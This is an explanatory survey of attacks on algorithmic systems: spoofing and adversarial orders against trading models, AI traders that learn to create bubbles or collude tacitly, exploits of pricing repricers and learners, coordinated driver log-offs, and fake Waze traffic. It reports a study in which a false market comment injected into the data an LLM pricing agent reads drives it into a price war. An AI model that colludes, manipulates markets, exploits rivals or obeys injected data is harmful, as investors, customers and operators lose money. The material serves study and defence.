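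The spoofer earned much less than the learners lost. When it bought a unit at a low price, pushed the price up with fake orders and then sold, its average profit in the smaller markets was 206.1, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without fake orders. In the larger markets, it was 50.5 compared with 46.3. The fake orders therefore added only about 4 in each case. This spoofer traded a single unit, and one with more capital could presumably earn more, but the results suggest that a spoofer's modest profit can come with much larger losses for others.

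When Wang and colleagues let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer of them learned from the order book. In most settings, some continued to do so because it remained profitable, so the spoofer still had traders to mislead. Total gains usually fell, but they were higher in markets with some learners than in markets with none.

The model leaves out much of real trading, but spoofing is well documented. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the Korean stock exchange's records, which identified individual accounts. It found that investors tried to unbalance the order book by placing orders that had little chance of being filled, usually in volatile shares of small companies with opaque management.

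Later simulations have reproduced the basic result with other kinds of trader. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated 1,010 traders, including ten fast programs that predicted short-term prices from the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Over 1,160 simulated trading days, spoofing harmed those ten programs, and the harm grew with the size of the fake orders up to a limit.

### Small orders against learned forecasts

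A program that learns its forecasting rule from data may react to patterns that no person would regard as evidence. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) trained models on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model read one minute of data on the average of the ten best buy and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price, and predicted whether that average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34 to 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing. Prices are so hard to predict that even profitable models beat guessing by only a few points.

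The researchers then let an attacker add orders to the book. The attacker used the model's own mathematics to calculate which extra orders would raise the model's error fastest, added a few, and repeated this until the prediction changed or the added orders passed $100,000 in value. The table shows the results for a four-layer neural network.

| Share | Correct without attack | With random orders worth over $2 million | With chosen orders | Average value of the chosen orders |
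|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

For Ford, the chosen orders came to 0.4 per cent of the shares in the book. They cost the attacker less than a dollar on average, since few of them traded and prices barely moved in a minute. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, against about $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. Adding even one share changed the average too coarsely for the attacker to fine-tune it.

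Goldblum and colleagues point out that this version of the attack is unrealistic because the attacker must know the victim's model and see the whole minute in advance. So they used their own model and past data to compute a single fixed pattern of orders, then tried it on other models and new data. Across pairs of models for Ford shares, the pattern changed between 10 and 40 per cent of the eligible correct predictions to the one the attacker wanted, with orders of about 1 per cent of the order book. The models were right only about a third of the time without the attack, so these percentages cover a minority of all predictions. The test also replayed historical data, so other traders could not react to the new orders.

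The computed pattern faked a downward trend with sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues note that the computer had rediscovered spoofing by itself, and that optimised orders may be harder for regulators to detect than ones devised by people. The 1,500 fake asks in the first example would mislead any sensible reader of the order book, but orders worth 0.4 per cent of the book would not. A model that reverses its forecast because of such small orders is flawed, like one that misreads a taped stop sign, and better training could reduce the flaw.

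*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) tested a related attack on three forecasting models with real share data. The attacker makes one small change, computed in advance, to the data a trading bot receives. The attack worked even when the attacker had no access to the bot's model. The paper concludes that the danger to trading is significantly higher than people had expected. However, altering a firm's data stream is harder than placing an order, unless the attacker can produce the alteration through trades.

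### The Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell to a low almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below its previous close. Most of the fall happened within a few minutes, and prices recovered much of it within about 20 minutes. During the Flash Crash, as it became known, shares in a few large companies briefly traded for a cent.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account that September. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought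 some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund group's program sold faster.

By this account, the crash was a feedback loop driven by accurate data on trading volume. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but here the volume came largely from traders reselling what they had just bought. In a 2017 paper in the Journal of Finance, Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors examined records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. These traders still held small positions for short periods, so they could not absorb a sale of that size.

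Neither account includes a spoofer, but on 21 April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Wang and Wellman's summary of the charges, his automated program placed about $200 million of sell orders before the crash and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before he cancelled them. The CFTC concluded that his orders had contributed to a serious imbalance in the order book, and noted that many traders compare total bids and asks when deciding what to do.

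By the CFTC's figures, Sarao's orders made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all E-mini asks. If the book had otherwise been balanced, they would have produced a persistent imbalance of between −0.11 and −0.17, much weaker than the −0.6 in the first example. Sarao also switched his program off at about 2:40 p.m., some minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

In a paper first released in 2016, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the messages traders sent to the exchange that day. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. Their data fit the regulators' 2010 explanation better, which was that a huge sale was carried out clumsily in an already unsettled market. They also built a simulation in which such a sale causes a crash without any manipulation.

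The simulation shows that the crash did not need a spoofer, but not that Sarao made no contribution. The government claimed only that he had contributed, a weaker claim than the headlines about him made. With a loop gain near 1, a modest extra push can matter, but so can almost any other sale that afternoon, and nobody has managed to separate their effects. The evidence for the big sale's influence is much stronger than the evidence for Sarao's.

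Navinder Sarao's spoofing is itself a documented attack. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and accepted that he had made about $12.9 million from it. In January 2020 a Chicago judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. The prosecution did not have to prove that he caused the 2010 flash crash.

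### Traders that learn to make a bubble

Spoofers mislead other traders about what they intend to do. Traders with enough money can also move a price by actually buying, if others follow them. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes a model he developed with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which AI traders learn to do this.

Positive-feedback investors in the model follow trends, buying after the price rises and selling after it falls. Arbitrageurs bet against wrong prices but have limited money. A few speculators have better information than everyone else. If the speculators all buy aggressively at once, they push the price above the asset's true value, and the trend followers then buy and push it higher. The arbitrageurs sell, but run out of capital before they can stop the rise. The speculators then sell together at the inflated price. The price falls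 back abruptly, and the trend followers take the losses. The same plan works in reverse, with the speculators driving the price too low.

This is hard to coordinate for two reasons. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so the plan falls apart just when it should become profitable. And if a speculator abandons the plan before there is a bubble, the others have little to punish them with. Human conspirators would need to talk to overcome these problems. The speculators in the simulations are programs that learn by trial and error, with a planning component that predicts how a trade now will change the market later. They settled on rules that tie each one's behaviour to the price, and these rules held the plan together without communication or shared intent.

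The strategy depends on how strongly the trend followers react. If the loop gain G is 0.2, a 1 per cent push by the speculators becomes 1.25 per cent, and the trend followers add little buying for the speculators to sell into. If G is 0.8, the same push becomes 5 per cent. In the simulations, strong trend following led the AI speculators to create and exploit bubbles. Prices became more volatile and the market more prone to sudden reversals.

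*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three economists, describes almost the opposite behaviour. Its AI speculators learn to trade less aggressively on what they know than they would if they were competing, so information reaches the price slowly and they all keep higher profits. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning cooperation without an agreement. Other investors get worse prices and find it harder to trade, although the speculators do not lure anyone into buying.

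The programs learned this restraint in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect an asset's true value, they learned to treat a large price deviation as a sign that another trader had become too aggressive. They responded by trading aggressively themselves until everyone's profits fell. The threat of this response deterred each program from breaking the restraint. As Dou told Knowledge at Wharton, "No one will trade too aggressively relative to others."

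In noisier markets, the same restraint came from a flaw in how the programs learned. An aggressive strategy has more variable results, and a program may drop it after one unlucky loss and never try it again, so the mistake is never corrected. When a strategy gets lucky, the program keeps using it, and further trials correct the false impression. The programs therefore settle on cautious strategies, and all the speculators earn more than they would if they learned better. The economists call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

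Models like these can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs or how much it costs investors. Both papers establish that traders can coordinate without talking, which matters because investigators of human cartels usually look for messages. They also identify conditions to watch for, such as heavy trend following. Dou and colleagues describe the collusion study as qualitative, a proof of concept. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, had said that machines in high-frequency trading already cooperate, but the study uses simulated markets, so it cannot confirm his claim.

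The collusion paper's assumption that every AI speculator runs the same learning algorithm with the same settings is especially doubtful. Dou and colleagues argue that real firms may converge in a similar way because they use similar underlying models, and because a firm that upgraded its algorithm would start an arms race that wiped out everyone's profits. But trading firms spend heavily on beating each other, and a firm may well upgrade and hope to stay ahead. The rules and participants of a real market also change, while the simulated speculators repeatedly meet the same few rivals.

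In several experiments, traders built on language models produced smaller bubbles than human traders do, or traded at prices close to an asset's true value, although changing their instructions could enlarge the bubbles. Programs that learn by trial and error may therefore be a poor guide to how agents built on language models would behave.

### Halts, price bands and hidden orders

The Flash Crash ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The timing suggests that the pause interrupted the feedback loop for long enough to let buyers return, but this is a single case, and nobody can say what the price would have done without the pause.

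US regulators have since adopted two broader safeguards. The first stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. The 7 and 13 per cent halts do not apply late in the day. The second safeguard sets a price band for each share. Exchanges reject trades at prices more than a set percentage from the average of the previous five minutes, generally 5 per cent for large companies and 10 per cent for small ones. If trading is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for at least five minutes.

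These rules stop the feedback loop for a while, which gives people time to check a false signal. The evidence on whether they calm markets is mixed. In a 2019 paper in the Journal of Financial Economics, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the single-share pauses that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. They found that pauses tended to break price trends and helped prices reflect information, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

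That last effect can make a halt dangerous, because traders who fear being locked in sell before the limit and so bring it closer. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On the scheme's fourth trading day, 7 January, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the authorities abandoned the scheme that night. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so the halt was probably not the only cause, but the rush to sell after each pause is what we would expect if traders feared being locked in.

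Pausing trading in one share can also disturb the price of another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Many of the funds held baskets of shares and normally traded close to the value of those shares. When trading in some of those shares was paused, the firms that keep a fund's price in line with its holdings could not tell what the fund was worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

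None of these limits would stop ordinary spoofing, which exploits moves of a fraction of a per cent. Even the AP post of 2013 moved the S&P 500 by only about 1 per cent. Only falls trigger the market-wide halts, so a false report that pushed the whole market up would not set them off.

Wang and colleagues tested a safeguard against spoofing that they call cloaking. The exchange hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the order book, so the spoofer must place fake orders further from the best prices and cannot see how many genuine orders are ahead of them. In their simulations, this greatly reduced both the rise in prices and the spoofer's profit. Most of the traders that learn from the order book could still do so with one or two levels hidden. With four hidden, many stopped using the book, and prices tracked the true value less well. A spoofer could try to uncover the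 hidden levels with small test orders, but this took many attempts at each step and risked unwanted trades. Others have proposed a fee for cancelled orders, but the honest firms that supply most of the waiting orders would also have to pay it, and some critics warn that it could slow the recovery from a crash.

### Proving what a trader meant to do

The Dodd-Frank ban on spoofing applies to futures and similar contracts, and the SEC pursues spoofing in shares under older anti-manipulation rules. The largest penalty for spoofing came in September 2020, when JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million to settle charges that its traders had spoofed the markets in precious metals and US government bonds over about eight years.

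Spoofing is hard to detect because cancelling orders is normal. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95 per cent of limit orders on Nasdaq, and half of all orders lasted less than a second. A spoofer's cancellations look like everyone else's but differ in intent. There are also too few confirmed cases to train a reliable detector. Investigators therefore look for patterns across thousands of orders, such as large orders that are repeatedly cancelled just after a small order on the other side trades. They also look for messages in which traders discuss what they are doing.

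Learning algorithms may leave no such messages. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, analyse when a learning algorithm will come to manipulate the order book on its own. Each order can be unobjectionable, and only the sequence is manipulative. They find that conditions on Nasdaq favour this kind of learning. A firm that told its program only to make money would not have intended to cancel any particular order, though the program might have learned that cancelling was profitable. Rules that depend on the trader's intent were written for people like Sarao, and it is unclear how a court would apply them to such a firm.

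## Behaviour that teaches pricing algorithms the wrong lesson

Programs that set shop prices, bid for advertising or match drivers to passengers respond to what other people do, such as the prices rivals set, the purchases customers make or the jobs drivers refuse. Someone who knows how a program responds can act to get the response they want. Unlike a spoofer's orders, these actions may be genuine, such as a completed sale or a driver logging off.

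### Rules that follow a rival's price

Many sellers on Amazon and eBay use repricers, programs that adjust a seller's prices as rivals change theirs. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) quotes one supplier, Repricer.com, as saying that a common strategy is to undercut competitors by one cent.

A decoy listing can exploit this rule. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $15 and sells it for $20, and its program always charges a cent less than the cheapest rival. An attacker lists the same lamp at $9, with one in stock and a long delivery time. The program drops to $8.99, and the attacker buys the shop's lamps for $6.01 less than they cost the shop, removes the decoy and resells them at $20. Aura, another supplier, recommends the standard defence of strict minimum and maximum prices, to avoid a "race to the bottom". With a minimum of $16, the shop would still make $1 on each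 lamp.

A maximum price matters too. In 2011, with no attacker involved, two sellers' programs pushed the Amazon price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. One program set its price slightly below the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent.

An attacker can learn a rival's pricing rule by testing it. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, simulated a rival whose program had learned its prices by trial and error and then stopped learning. The attacker tried many prices, learned how the rival responded to each, and picked the most profitable sequence. When all customers bought from the cheapest seller, the attacker earned 0.600 per round and the rival earned nothing. When customers cared less about price, the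 attacker earned 0.363 and the rival 0.229.

Finding the best sequence took between 420 and 1,451 rounds, depending on the rival's program. Against a rival that changes its price every 15 minutes, that would take about 4 to 15 days.

The rival recovered its profits by retraining its program, but repeated rounds of attack and retraining slowly lowered profits overall. Rocher and colleagues found that the attacker could avoid this by steering both firms to high prices. In the first market, each firm then earned 0.300, so the rival had little reason to retrain, and customers paid the higher prices.

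### Sellers who train their buyers

A program that never stops learning can also be misled, depending on how it learns. The standard theory concerns no-regret learners. A learner's regret after T rounds is

regret = (total reward from the best single action, repeated throughout) − (total reward the learner received).

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that most advertisers bidding on the search engine Bing behave roughly like this.

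Many no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. A seller can exploit this.

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item per round for 1,200 rounds. The buyer values the item at 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, and keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price brings the seller 300 in total. The seller could instead give the item away for 600 rounds and then charge 1.

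- When the item is worth 1 to the buyer, buying never loses money, so the buyer always buys.
- When it is worth 1/2, each free item adds 1/2 to the record for buying, and each later purchase subtracts 1/2. The record stays positive until the last round, so the buyer pays twice what the item is worth for 600 rounds.
- When it is worth 1/4, the record rises by 1/4 and then falls by 3/4 per round. It reaches zero at round 800, and the buyer stops.

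The seller earns 200 between rounds 600 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and 200 afterwards, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400. The buyer has no regret, because never buying would have left it no better off when the item was worth 1/2 or 1/4.

| Seller's method | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 |
| Minimum bid of 1/2, cut to 1/4 after 400 rounds | 350 |
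| Free for 600 rounds, then a price of 1 | 400 |
| Best scheme against a mean-based buyer | Almost 600 |

The last figure is nearly everything the items are worth to the buyer. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can get this close against any mean-based buyer over enough rounds, without knowing how often the buyer has each value. But their scheme needs an unusual auction that tempts buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. The method that earns 350 works even if the buyer never overbids. A buyer who values the item at 1 keeps bidding 1/2 after the minimum falls, because that bid still has the higher average payoff over past rounds.

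They also designed a buying algorithm against which a seller cannot do noticeably better than by charging the best fixed price. For each value the buyer might place on the item, the algorithm checks how it would have done by behaving as if the item were worth less. In the example, a buyer with value 1/2 would notice that the buyer with value 1/4 had sensibly stopped at round 800.

### When the best record is the wrong guide

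In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended the analysis to any two-player game with a fixed list of actions. They call the player who exploits the learner the optimizer. They compare the optimizer's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn per round by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best reply. They prove that, under a mild condition on the learner's actions, the optimizer can always earn about this much against a no-regret learner. In some games it can earn far more.

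The table adapts their example, with 0.1 in place of a small variable reward. Each cell gives the optimizer's reward, then the learner's.

| Optimizer's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Whatever mixture of Top and Bottom the optimizer announces, the learner's best reply leaves it with 0 or less.

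Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the best total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner plays Left and collects 50, while Middle would have lost 500. The optimizer then plays Bottom for the other 500. Left loses 1 per round, so its total falls to 0 after 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right, whose total is still 0. Middle would earn 1 per round, but its total starts at −500 and only gets back to 0 in the last round. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 900.

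The learner ends with 0, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game, so it has no regret. But it would have gained 450 if it had played Middle every time it chose Right. Algorithms with no swap regret avoid this kind of mistake, because they do about as well as if they had replaced every use of one action with the best alternative. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner. The optimizer also cannot beat it if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

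Both papers are theoretical, and neither documents a seller or bidder who has used these methods. They assume a single learner whose algorithm doesn't change, many rounds, and an opponent who either knows what each outcome is worth to the learner or doesn't need to. With several buyers, a seller cannot give the item away as carelessly and still collect nearly its full value. Finding the best plan can also be difficult. Deng and colleagues left that problem open, and later papers, including *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), study how hard it is.

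### Language models as exploiters

The no-swap-regret guarantee protects a learner only in the long run. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had pricing agents built on language models compete with standard learning algorithms in a simulated market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. An agent that updated its prices every 25 rounds took 71 to 72 per cent of the total profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four learners, one of which had the guarantee. Markets with only learners that saw just their own profits took 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle near competitive prices. The agent gained its advantage mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting, without teaching them anything false.

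In another run, an agent did get its rival to raise its price. The rival raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round, the agent charged the same price as the rival. The two split the customers, which the rival's rule counted as a sale, so the rival raised its price and the agent followed. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21. This was a single run, but the agent's behaviour resembles that of the AI speculators that learned to exploit trend followers in simulated share markets.

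Learners that can see the rival's price can calculate what every other price would have earned, and they did much better. One of them kept its price a step or two below the agent's high prices and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 rounds. Bichler and colleagues conclude that the agents' advantage largely disappears against such learners.

### A sentence that starts a price war

Language models can also be the target. In *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026), one firm can edit the market information that its rival's pricing agent reads, but not the agent's instructions. The firm can write prices as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", change the order in which competitors appear, or add a vague comment. None of these edits includes an instruction about what to charge.

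Each simulated market ran for 300 rounds. Lee and Park measured the result with an index of the firms' average profit, on which 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is the level they would earn as a monopoly. With the study's costs and demand, an index of about −1.95 means zero profit, and anything lower means the firms are losing money.

One comment falsely described market conditions as "stagnating with weakening demand", when demand in the simulation never changed. The table shows the comment's effect on three commercial models in two-firm markets, along with two defences.

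| Model | No attack | With the comment | Comment removed | Limits on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

The comment wiped out nearly all the profit in the markets run by the two OpenAI models. Some small open models did worse. The index for Google's Gemma-9B fell from −0.15 to −3.84, a loss per round almost as large as the normal competitive profit. Even so, larger models were not reliably safer. Neutral sentences tested individually in the same place had no clear effect, so the comment's content mattered.

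Some of the figures varied between runs. Without any attack, the small Llama-8B model scored −1.19 in the main experiment and 0.79 in a later set of runs. With the comment, it scored −3.95 and −3.09, a large drop in both cases.

The attacker would share the damage. The other firm's price moved by 83 to 99 per cent as much as the target's, because it had to respond to the cheaper rival. Starting a price war makes sense only for a firm that can outlast its rival or that cares more about disruption than profit. Edits to the format of prices sometimes had the opposite effect. They raised the index for Llama-8B by 1.28 on average, which would benefit both sellers at their customers' expense.

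An agent that knows demand has no good reason to sell at cost because of a vague comment, so this is partly a flaw in the model, like misreading a stop sign with tape on it. Deleting the comment solved most of the problem, but in a real market the comment might be true and useful. The price limits kept each agent's price at or above cost and stopped it changing by more than 15 per cent per round. They helped little because agents could still sell at cost, and the limits made the result worse for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and Park suggest that an attacker might get in through a company that formats price data or supplies market commentary, but they don't claim that anyone has done so.

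### Drivers who log off together

Uber and Lyft use surge pricing, raising fares when passengers outnumber available drivers. In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were causing the shortage themselves. According to its report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, the 120 to 150 drivers in the waiting lot switched off their apps for a minute or two several times a night. One driver said that they did this five minutes before a plane landed. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes the driver as saying that fares then surged by "$10, $12, sometimes $19", and everyone switched their apps back on.

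The evidence comes from the drivers, and neither company publicly confirmed the surges, so the case is not quite a documented attack. The tactic had already been reported in 2017, when Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described drivers organising log-offs, based on interviews in London and New York and posts on an online forum. Uber replied that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed.

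The airport suited the tactic because the drivers could see each other and knew when passengers would arrive. Drivers scattered across a city would find it harder, since anyone who stayed online would pick up the waiting passengers. A platform could also weaken the tactic by averaging the number of available drivers over time. If every driver logged off for two minutes, a 15-minute average would fall by only 13 per cent. Averaging would also delay the response to a real shortage.

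Couriers can raise their pay by refusing work. In the #DeclineNow campaign, couriers for the US delivery company DoorDash urged each other to turn down any order paying less than $7. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their 2024 paper on the campaign that the platform offers a refused order to another courier for slightly more money.

Simple arithmetic shows how many couriers must take part. Suppose an order starts at $3, the platform offers it to couriers at random, and each refusal raises the offer by 25 cents. Members of the campaign refuse anything below $7, and everyone else accepts. The offer then reaches $7 only if 16 members in a row refuse it.

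| Share of couriers refusing | Average pay for the order | Chance the order reaches $7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.25 | About 1 in 65,000 |
| 90% | $4.83 | 19% |
| 99% | $6.68 | 85% |

When half the couriers take part, the others get nearly all the orders, at slightly better pay. Economists have long seen this free-rider problem as the main obstacle to collective action.

### How small a group can be

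Other groups can succeed with far fewer members. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues with the formal theory of algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate their behaviour to steer a machine-learning model. In their 2023 paper, members plant a particular pattern in their own data and always pair it with the answer they want the model to learn. If the model learns the best prediction for the data it receives, then

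success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

Here success is how often the model gives the group's answer when the pattern is present. α is the group's share of the data, and ξ (xi) is how often the pattern occurs in everyone else's data. Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly that data favours a different answer.

Suppose Δ is 1, the worst case for the group. If the pattern occurs in 0.1 per cent of ordinary data, a group that supplies 1 per cent of all the data succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. If it occurs in 10 per cent of ordinary data, the group must supply half of all the data for the same guarantee. A rare pattern is easier to take over because few other people's records conflict with the group's. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, and very small groups gained significant control over the model. People who coordinate to promote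 songs can use the same principle.

The couriers have no rare pattern to use. The platform treats a campaign member's refusal like any other, and once one courier accepts, later refusals have no effect. How large the group must be therefore depends on what it wants to teach the system, and the formula doesn't apply to an algorithm that just counts available drivers.

Several groups may also act at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome then depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims align. *Crowding Out The Noise* examines a possible defence called differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. This method makes coordinated groups less effective, including those with a fair complaint.

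### Manipulation or bargaining

Lyft treated the airport log-offs as possible misconduct. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company takes allegations of "fraudulent behavior" very seriously and that drivers can lose their accounts for such behaviour. On this view, the drivers faked a shortage and passengers paid for it. Under Uber's policy, the company might log out drivers who kept declining trips but would not permanently close their accounts for it.

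The drivers said they were responding to low pay. One told WJLA that Uber was taking 35 to 40 per cent. Earlier the same month, drivers had openly gone on strike and asked passengers to boycott the apps (Romo and Wamsley, 2019, *Uber and Lyft Drivers are striking*). An open strike can affect the algorithm in much the same way as a secret log-off. Before one strike, FOX 5's *Uber, Lyft drivers to strike Wednesday across U.S. over declining wages* warned travellers to expect surge pricing and longer waits.

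During another strike at Reagan National, Uber told WUSA9 that the average driver in the region made over $32 an hour "while active on the app". That figure may leave out the time drivers spend waiting in the lot.

The drivers' strongest argument is that they may log off whenever they like. The companies cite this freedom when they classify drivers as independent contractors rather than employees. That classification also weakens the drivers' legal position, because US competition law protects employees who strike but is less certain to protect contractors who agree on a price.

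The airport drivers gave the system a false count of available drivers by logging off while they sat in the lot ready to work. That deception makes the log-off a system-level attack, unlike a protest that coordinates genuine complaints. Low pay may still have given the drivers a fair grievance. A courier who turns down a $4 order, by contrast, gives the platform accurate information about what pay the courier will not accept.

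## Phantom traffic and false demand on the roads

The drivers at Reagan National misled Uber and Lyft about their own availability. Navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze depend on reports from millions of phones, and one person can send many of those reports.

### How phone locations become routes

While a navigation app is running, the phone regularly sends its location to the service, which works out the phone's road and speed. The service combines recent speeds on each stretch of road and divides the stretch's length by the combined speed to estimate the travel time. It then searches for the fastest route. Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, built a simplified service that works this way, using the last five minutes of reports and updating every 30 seconds. Commercial services also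 use past traffic patterns, and Google Maps predicts arrival times with a neural network.

If an attacker reports slow cars that do not exist, the estimated travel time on that road rises, and the service sends drivers another way once a detour looks quicker. This is a system-level attack because the detour would be the better choice if the jam were real. The distortion is the extra time drivers spend on the roads, or sometimes the time they save.

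### What a false delay does to two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip each morning by road A or road B. If x drivers use a road, the trip takes

A: 10 + x/100 minutes

B: 15 + x/100 minutes.

Drivers switch roads until neither is quicker, which happens when 750 are on A and 250 are on B and both trips take 17.5 minutes. Traffic engineers call this a Wardrop equilibrium.

Now an attacker makes the service report a false delay on A, and all the drivers believe it. Drivers switch from A to B until the reported time on A, including the false delay, equals the time on B.

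| False delay on A | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | True time on A | True time on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 17.5 min | 17.5 min | 17.5 min |
| 2.5 min | 625 | 375 | 16.25 min | 18.75 min | 17.2 min |
| 5 min | 500 | 500 | 15 min | 20 min | 17.5 min |
| 10 min | 250 | 750 | 12.5 min | 22.5 min | 20 min |

A false ten-minute delay on A adds 2.5 minutes to the average trip, but the smallest false delay, 2.5 minutes, shortens it by about 19 seconds. When drivers have accurate information and settle into equilibrium, each extra driver on A adds 0.01 minutes to the trips of about 750 people, while each extra driver on B adds the same to the trips of only about 250. Drivers have no reason to consider that difference, so too many choose A. The 2.5-minute false delay moves enough of them to B to minimize the average trip time. Any false delay above five minutes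 makes the average trip longer than it would be with accurate information.

*On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (2022) uses this comparison to measure damage. The price of anarchy is the average travel time when drivers choose selfishly, divided by the lowest possible average. The paper's "poisoned" version replaces the first average with the average under attack. For the two roads, the ratio without an attack is 17.5/17.19, or 1.02, and the ten-minute lie raises it to 1.16. In the paper's model, the attacker moves first and drivers respond to the false conditions. In a case study of an evacuation, the attacker finds a damaging lie by trial and error. The work is theoretical and assumes that drivers settle into the new equilibrium, which takes time.

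The damage also depends on how many people use the app. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 drivers use it, and the rest know the true times from experience. The ten-minute lie sends all 300 to B, and the other 700 take A. The average trip is then 17.3 minutes, slightly shorter than with no lie, although the app's users take a minute longer than everyone else.

### False jams on Waze and Google Maps

In 2014 Meital Ben Sinai, Nimrod Partush, Shir Yadid and Eran Yahav of the Technion, an Israeli university, showed that they could create false traffic jams on Waze using no more than 15 emulators. An emulator is a program that imitates a whole phone, including its location sensor, so it can report a drive that never took place.

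Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, simulated phones using far less computing power. An ordinary laptop could run only about ten emulators, so they wrote short scripts that sent the same messages as the Waze app. One server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders" using 2 per cent of its processing power. In the middle of the night, the researchers had all 1,000 report that they were travelling at 15 miles per hour on a remote Texas highway. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map for the whole hour of the test.

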